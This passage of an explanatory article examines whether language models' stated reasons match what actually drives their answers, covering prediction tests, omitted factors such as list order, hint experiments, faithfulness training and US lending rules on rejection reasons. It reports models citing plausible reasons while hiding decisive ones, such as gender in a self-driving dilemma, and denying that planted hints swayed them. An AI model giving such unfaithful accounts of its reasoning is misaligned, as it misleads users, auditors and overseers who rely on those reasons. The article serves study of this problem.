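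In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5's put most weight on her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the comparison profile, she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. Given each model's explanation, all five predictors correctly expected GPT-5.2 to switch to "no" and Sonnet 4.5 to stay with "yes".

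The score is the normalised gain, which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. Errors fell from 275 to about 180 per 1,000 predictions, and the score is this reduction as a share of the original errors, 0.0955 / 0.275, or 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made the predictions worse. The score measures only the net change, so explanations that corrected 120 predictions but made 25 correct ones wrong would score the same as explanations that corrected 95 and made none wrong.

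The researchers used seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of cases from each. Three are medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), and the others cover employees leaving, personal income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except for the moral dilemmas, both cases in a pair come from the dataset, which avoids unlikely combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary.

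### Eighteen models and five predictors

The 18 tested models belong to the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all released in 2025. The predictors were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Explanations helped for every tested model, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are some of the results, averaged over the predictors:

| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong despite the explanation |
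|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. For the Qwen models, the explanation addressed to the user helped predictors more than the reasoning trace did. The traces were about five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

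No predictor could reach 100%, because a model's answers vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests that treat a single run as definitive. In this experiment, each model answered each profile once, but the researchers also reran two models to find the highest achievable score. A predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Predictions based on the explanations achieved a little under half of that gain for Qwen and well under half for Gemma, so random variation accounts for only a minority of the remaining errors.

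In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed human participants and two language models a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, then asked them to predict its answer to a reworded version. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car was changed to one about a sports car. Both the people and the language models predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker language model and 15 for the stronger one. These figures probably overstate how much the explanations helped, because the language models could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker one scored 40.5% without explanations, which is below chance, so it may have improved partly by guessing more often.

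### Fewer false alarms

Much of the improvement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* came from predictors less often predicting that the tested model's answer would change. When the model gave the same answer to both profiles, predictors without the explanation wrongly predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, they did so in 12% to 20%.

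The explanations may have been less useful for spotting real changes. With them, Qwen3-32B's false alarm rate as a predictor fell by 18.4 percentage points, but its overall accuracy rose by only 11.9. If we assume, for illustration, that the tested models changed their answer in a quarter of the pairs, the published figures imply that Qwen3-32B caught about 76% of the real changes without explanations and only 69% with them. Explanations helped this predictor catch real changes only if answers changed in more than about 35% of pairs. For the other predictors, the threshold lies between 11% and 37%. An observer misses a real change when the explanation gives no sign that the altered factor matters, so explanations can improve prediction overall while making some omitted factors harder to notice.

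Under the same assumption, an observer who always predicted "no change" would be right 75% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for predictors without explanations and 79% with them. Measured from this 75% baseline, the average normalised gain would be 16% instead of 28%.

Explanations also helped stronger predictors less. They raised the accuracy of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by about 5 percentage points each, and that of the other three predictors by 11 to 12. The difference is smaller when measured as the share of errors removed, which was just under a quarter for the two stronger predictors and about a third for the others.

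### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. The experiment's most important control therefore replaces a model's explanation with one from another family's model that gave the same answer. The comparison covers the top three models in each family and excludes predictors related to the tested model or to the model that wrote the explanation.

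| Family of the tested model | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predictors anticipate its next answer more than another model's explanation did, so it contains information specific to that model. In the case of the employee who might leave, all five predictors were wrong about both models when the researchers swapped the two models' explanations.

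The table also shows that another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, even though that model had no information about the tested model except one answer. Predictors therefore learned mostly what any capable model would say in support of that answer, and little that was specific to the tested model. This fits the suggestion that models mostly write what usually counts as a good reason.

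The remaining advantage of a few points does not prove that models can observe their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues note that a model might instead have learned facts about itself during training. Being able to read its own reasoning trace may also help a model, but the Gemma models, which don't produce traces, also did slightly better with their own explanations.

Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 judge hundreds of employees might explain its answer as well as GPT-5.2 does. Karvonen and colleagues tested a version of this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own or the other's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, so an outsider with enough evidence could match a model's self-knowledge. But the test used yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't rule out an advantage in written explanations.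 GPT-4o's partly accurate reports of its installed weights suggest that models have some self-knowledge.

### When every predictor was wrong

Across the ten models with published figures, all five predictors got the model's next answer wrong for between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls these explanations "highly misleading". That term is a little too strong, because the count includes cases the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

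Some explanations clearly mislead. In one dilemma, a self-driving car can continue into a barrier and kill four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Both justified this by the principle that a car should not actively swerve into people, and neither mentioned gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve.

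To see which features led to such failures, the researchers divided the failure rate when a feature changed by the rate when it did not. For predictions of income, the ratio was about 1.3 for occupation and 1.4 or 1.6 for education (the paper gives both figures). For breast cancer, it was 1.83 for radiation therapy but close to 1 for the tumour's degree of malignancy, even though malignancy had the most influence on the models' answers.

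Race, sex and age also had ratios near 1 for income. The researchers conclude that models mainly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not hiding social bias. That conclusion is reasonable for these data, but the test would barely detect biases as small as those in the hiring experiments. If gender shifts decisions by 3 percentage points, an observer who assumes it has no effect will still be right in nearly every case.

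The average normalised gain was also much lower for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars (6.0%) than for medical profiles about diabetes (42.8%). For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the car dilemmas, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, the gains were 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

Explanations raised accuracy in predicting a model's next answer by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 when it reported low confidence. The models' own answers were correct 57% of the time at high confidence and 68% at low, so stated confidence was not a sign that an answer was correct.

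### A useful explanation can still omit a stronger factor

These gains are compatible with the adviser study, where 57.6% of responses left out a factor with more influence than one they cited. Suppose a model recommends Adviser 7 and cites the client's goals, age and assets, in that order. An experimenter changes each of five factors in ten test cases. An observer who has read the explanation predicts a new recommendation whenever a cited factor changes, and the same recommendation otherwise.

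| Factor changed | Place in the explanation | Times the choice changes, out of 10 | Observer's prediction | Correct predictions, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial goals | First | 9 | Change | 9 |
| Age | Second | 7 | Change | 7 |
| Investible assets | Third | 3 | Change | 3 |
| What she wants in an adviser | Uncited | 5 | No change | 5 |
| Marital status | Uncited | 0 | No change | 10 |

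The observer gets 34 of 50 predictions right, or 68%. Guessing at random would get 50%, so the normalised gain is 0.18 / 0.50, or 36%, about as high as for any of the 18 real models. The explanation is useful because it gives the two strongest reasons, but it also cites the client's assets and omits what she wants in an adviser, which changes the choice more often than her assets do. If the model had cited that factor instead of her assets, the observer would have got 38 predictions right and the gain would have been 52%.

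The two measures also count omissions differently. In the adviser study, leaving out a single factor counts against a response, but in the prediction test an omission matters only when the omitted factor changes. If a profile has ten features and each comparison changes two at random, a given feature changes in one comparison out of five on average.

The prediction test also let models write a paragraph and list any number of factors, whereas the adviser study allowed exactly three. A short explanation has to leave something out, and Siegel and colleagues examined this trade-off between brevity and completeness across 75 models. Applying both measures to the same explanations would show how much of the difference comes from the format, but nobody has done this.

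### What a prediction test misses

An explanation can get a perfect score and still omit a factor that the test cases never vary. The comparisons in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* change the facts in a profile but not its layout. They can't detect an effect of layout, or of an operator instruction that stays the same in every case.

Karvonen and colleagues found a case where list order was such a factor. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to write a story about two of them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its reasoning trace was that the show had been a big hit. When they moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it only 4 times in 30. An observer who tested the stated reason by substituting more or less famous shows in the same positions would not have discovered the effect of list order.

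A prediction test also can't measure the value of an explanation that names a factor the observer would have guessed anyway. If a model's explanation for predicting diabetes is high blood sugar, it may be entirely faithful, but most observers would have assumed that already. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted how a separate program would classify texts. On several datasets, they were right more than 70% of the time when told only the task and the category names, although the program had misclassified half of the texts. Explanations improved their predictions only slightly. The models may have been classifying the texts themselves and making little use of information about how the program did it.

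Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" so that predictors would have to use the explanations. The best-scoring explanations only revealed which category each label stood for and contained no information about how the program decided. An explanation can therefore improve predictions without describing the reasons for a decision. Similarly, if a model's explanation calls a case clear-cut, predictors have reason to expect the same answer next time, whether or not the stated reasons are the real ones.

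The positive result may not extend to ordinary conversations. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain unusual behaviour and mistakes in their own responses, mostly to real users' prompts. Before any special training, these explanations did not help any of five predictor models judge which edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. The predictors had already read the whole conversation, so they may have worked out the obvious causes without the explanations. A request for a hotel or an adviser falls between the profiles and ordinary conversations. The options often have a few comparable features, as the profiles did, but the user can phrase the request in any way.

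## How far to rely on a model's stated reasons

How far to rely on a stated reason depends on what the reader needs it for. A traveller who reads that a hotel is rated 4.7 and costs $129 can check both facts and decide whether they matter to her. They are good arguments for the hotel even if the model picked it because it came first in the list. Other uses depend on the true cause:

| Use of the stated reason | Is a good argument enough? | What happens if the reason is not the cause |
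|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to take advice | Usually, if the user can check the facts | The user may overlook a better option |
| Finding the source of an error | No | Staff correct something that made no difference |
| Deciding which outputs a person should review | No | Reviewers look at the wrong cases |
| Showing that race or gender had no influence | No | A biased decision passes the check |

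Pawar and colleagues recommend treating an explanation used for monitoring, finding errors or escalation as "a set of testable claims" about the model's behaviour. Even a true argument can mislead a person taking advice if it leaves out something important, such as the commission on a sponsored flight.

### Do reasons make people follow wrong advice?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 participants who answered difficult factual questions. The researchers prepared responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity and presented them as coming from an invented model called Theta. This let them control whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or sources.

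Explanations made participants rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when it had no explanation.

Earlier studies support this. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites them as showing that explanations can increase reliance on a model and that expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. It also cites evidence that people are more sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent than to whether they are correct.

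The Theta questions had right answers, so the results may not fully carry over to choosing a hotel or an adviser. The results do suggest that users should look for inconsistencies. A single recommendation may not contain any, but asking again can reveal them.

### Checking one recommendation by asking again

The user should start a new conversation for each rerun, because a model that can read its earlier answer may just repeat it. She should first repeat the original request several times. If the recommendation keeps changing, the options are probably close, and the reason given for any one answer deserves little weight. She can then try three edits:

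- Reverse the order of the options. If the choice changes, list order probably influenced it.
- Remove a cited factor from every option, for example by deleting all the prices. If the model still picks the same hotel, price was not necessary, although it may have been one of two reasons that were each enough.
- Change an uncited factor that she suspects, such as a mention of her job that suggests a high income.

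Suppose a traveller asks the model five times with the original list and five times with the list reversed. The model picks Hotel Marlowe all five times with the original list, but only once with the reversed list. If order had no effect, the four answers naming another hotel would be equally likely to appear with either list.

Ten answers can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 6 of them, all four answers that name another hotel fall in the reversed group, and in another 6 all four fall in the original group. Chance would therefore produce a gap this large in 12 out of 252 cases, or 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. A result of 5 and 2 would miss that threshold, because chance produces a gap that large about 17% of the time. With only three reruns of each version, even a result of 3 and 0 would occur by chance 10% of the time.

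A traveller who tries three edits also has three chances of a false alarm, so she should look for a result of 5 and 0, which has a probability of 0.8%. Smaller effects take many more reruns. By a standard formula, these numbers give roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% threshold:

| How often the model picks the hotel, before and after the edit | Reruns of each version |
|---|---|
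| 90% and 30% | about 10 |
| 90% and 60% | about 30 |
| 60% and 50% | about 400 |

One person can therefore detect only large effects. That is usually enough, because a factor that changes one answer in ten probably didn't decide the one she got. She can also test only the inputs she controls, which exclude the operator's hidden instructions and the order of hotels that the chatbot finds itself.

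### What a full test costs an organisation

The adviser experiment tests each of 18 factors with two interventions, one for necessity and one for sufficiency, and reruns each intervention three times. That takes 108 calls to the model per case (18 × 2 × 3), or 86,400 calls for 100 clients and eight models. Testing a request with three or four risky passages in the same way takes only 18 or 24 calls.

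A company can cut the cost by testing a random sample of cases, fewer factors, or both. Suppose it makes 10,000 recommendations a month:

| Test | Calls per case | Cases | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors, both interventions | 108 | 10,000 | 1,080,000 |
| The same test on a sample | 108 | 200 | 21,600 |
| All factors, necessity only | 54 | 200 | 10,800 |
| Four suspect factors, necessity only | 12 | 200 | 2,400 |
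| Four suspect factors and the unchanged input, ten reruns of each | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |

A sample of 200 cases would measure an omission rate near 58% to within about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the system but not any one client's match. The last row is probably the best use of a limited budget, since three reruns are too few to distinguish an effect from chance in a single case.

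The company should test any factor it is not allowed to use, the factors with the most influence in a small run of the full test, those proposed by an automated search for unmentioned factors, and a few chosen at random. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

The company could rerun each case five times without changes and have a person review those where the recommendation varies. This would take 50,000 calls a month and would not depend on the stated reasons. It would miss cases where the model makes the same mistake every time.

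### Asking the model about a factor

The easiest remedy is to ask the model whether something influenced it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, studied this in 9,154 trials with 11 models. In the main experiment, each question contained a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a tag marking that answer as verified. Without special instructions, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether the models had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, they reported noticing a hint in 99.4% of these trials.

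Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out, but the evidence for this is weak. Every question in the main experiment contained a hint, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. A model can also notice a hint without being influenced by it.

The more relevant figure comes from 382 cases where a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When asked, the models admitted that the hint had influenced them in 65 cases (17%) and denied it in 317. Only about 33 responses denied noticing a hint, so most of the denials must have been about its influence. Some of these denials may have been correct. The models also gave 1,075 wrong answers that no hint had suggested, so some of the hinted answers were probably ordinary mistakes.

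Mehta did not ask the follow-up question on inputs without hints, so nobody knows how often it produces false admissions. Another remedy is to tell the model to look for hints and report them before answering. When this was tested on inputs without hints, 68.2% of 220 responses were counted as reporting one. That figure may be too high, because the grading program searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted "I see no hints" as a report.

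The instruction also seemed to make the models easier to mislead. The share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, though differences between the questions may explain part of these changes.

Asking directly is therefore a quick way to find factors to test, but neither a yes nor a no proves whether a factor mattered. Of the seven kinds of hint in the experiment, models most often followed a statement that a usually reliable user favoured an answer (45.5% of trials). A user who wants independent advice is therefore better off not telling the model which option she prefers.

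### Changing the prompt

The wording of a request may affect how faithful the explanation is, but no prompt works best everywhere. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (2025), McMillan, Dominici and colleagues applied Matton's faithfulness score to 20 social-bias questions and 20 medical questions. On the social-bias questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored between 0.254 and 0.613, depending on the prompt. The 90% intervals for these two scores overlap (−0.06 to 0.54 and 0.32 to 0.91), so the true difference could be much smaller.

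Simply asking GPT-4.1-mini to think step by step worked best on those questions. Asking for an explanation only after the answer, as chatbot users often do, scored 0.419 on the social-bias questions and 0.063 on the medical ones. But for the smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, asking for the explanation after the answer worked best on the medical questions, scoring 0.418.

An organisation therefore can't assume a prompt that works well elsewhere will suit its own model and task. In the adviser experiment, too, special prompts didn't consistently help, and longer reasoning helped only partly.

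### Training for faithful explanations

Training has produced larger gains, but in a narrow setting. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not.

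Suppose a user asks a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the model changes its answer to "to take credit" when the user writes that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the word "secretly".

The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a task that was not part of the training. If half of the insertions changed the answer, and omitting one that did was as common as mentioning one that didn't, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the explanations correctly mentioned or omitted about 83% of insertions.

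The skill transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases that stated a user's opinion, but Qwen3 did not. Training on users' opinions did not help either model with random words. A bank that wanted faithful reasons for adviser matches would probably have to train on changes to client profiles, and it would need a model it can train.

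Cheah and colleagues also trained the models just to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The predictions became accurate, with a correlation above 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the same influences in their explanations. So a model that has been trained to answer a direct question about a factor may still leave that factor out of its explanation.

### Computing the reasons outside the model

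An organisation can also use a conventional program to rank the options and a separate calculation to find the factors that contributed most, and have the language model only put those factors into words. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) propose this design for recommending groceries that a customer may want to buy again.

They described each pair of customer and product by 28 features, such as how often the customer buys the product and how long ago she last bought it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated whether she would buy it next time and cited three features. The researchers then replaced those features with typical values and measured how much worse a conventional ranking program became. For comparison, they did the same with three random features and with three chosen by TreeSHAP, a method that calculates each feature's contribution from the program itself.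 The table gives the loss in ranking quality for the first five products, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Three features chosen by | Instacart data | Dunnhumby data | Private grocery data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.074 |
| Chance | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |

The language models' choices were useful on two datasets but no better than chance on the third. Each dataset included only 100 customers, so small differences mean little. The conventional programs ranked products better than the language models did, so this design doesn't necessarily make the recommendations worse.

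The language models described features much better than they chose them. In 3,599 explanations, about 95% of the kinds of reason in the text matched the cited features, and 99.6% of the numbers were right. But the text included only 74% of the kinds of reason the model had cited. Even a model that only has to write up a list of reasons may leave some out, which a fixed template would not do.

Cao and colleagues did not test the full design, because the models chose the features they described. The researchers also did not test whether customers preferred this wording to a template. The design suits choices with a few comparable features and a record of past outcomes. It would be harder to use for a client like Ruth, whose notes record in her own words what she wants in an adviser.

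### Showing that a characteristic made no difference

An auditor who has to show that a model did not use an applicant's race or gender can't rely on the model's stated reasons, because a biased explanation can look just like a fair one. She has to change the race or gender in the application and compare the model's decisions. This test can put an upper limit on the effect, though it can't prove that the effect is zero.

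Suppose she makes two versions of each of 1,000 applications, and the model's decision differs in 50 pairs, 25 in each direction. The average effect is zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the decision differed in 200 pairs, the margin would be about 2.8 points, close to the 3.4-point average of the hidden effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found. To reduce the margin to half a point, she would need about 7,700 applications, even if the decision differed in only 5% of pairs.

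She should also check results separately for each job or type of loan, in case opposite effects cancel out. She should also test factors that can stand in for the characteristic. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### The reasons that American lenders must give

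In the United States, a lender that rejects a credit application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*).

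If the lender uses a scoring system, it must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the rejection, even if the applicant can't see what that factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore requires faithful reasons, including ones that sound implausible. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

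This duty has survived recent changes to the guidance and the regulation. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices, one about complex algorithms and one about sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The circulars were guidance on how to apply the rule, which still stands.

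Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group. Treating applicants differently because of race or sex remains illegal, as National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains, and so does using a neutral factor as an intentional proxy. Whether a model used a protected characteristic itself may therefore matter more than before.

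Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans and copies the three factors it lists into the rejection notice. The official interpretation covers scoring systems and the judgement of "the person making the decision", and a language model isn't clearly either. But if the model's list omits a principal reason, the notice probably won't accurately describe what the lender considered. Such omissions were common in the adviser experiment, although the rate for loans could differ.

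Making the model choose from a fixed list of reasons could also lead it to give a false one. It might reject an applicant because of the tone of her letter and then cite "income" because tone is not on the list. According to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile, a lender can't satisfy the requirement by ticking the closest reason on a form if it didn't use that factor.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using either the average for all applicants or the average for those who just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. A language model's own list of reasons does not come from such scores, so a lender would need separate evidence that the list contains the right factors.

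It would be safer to let a conventional scoring system make the decision and select the reasons. The lender could then use a language model to word the notice, but would still have to check that the text included every principal reason.
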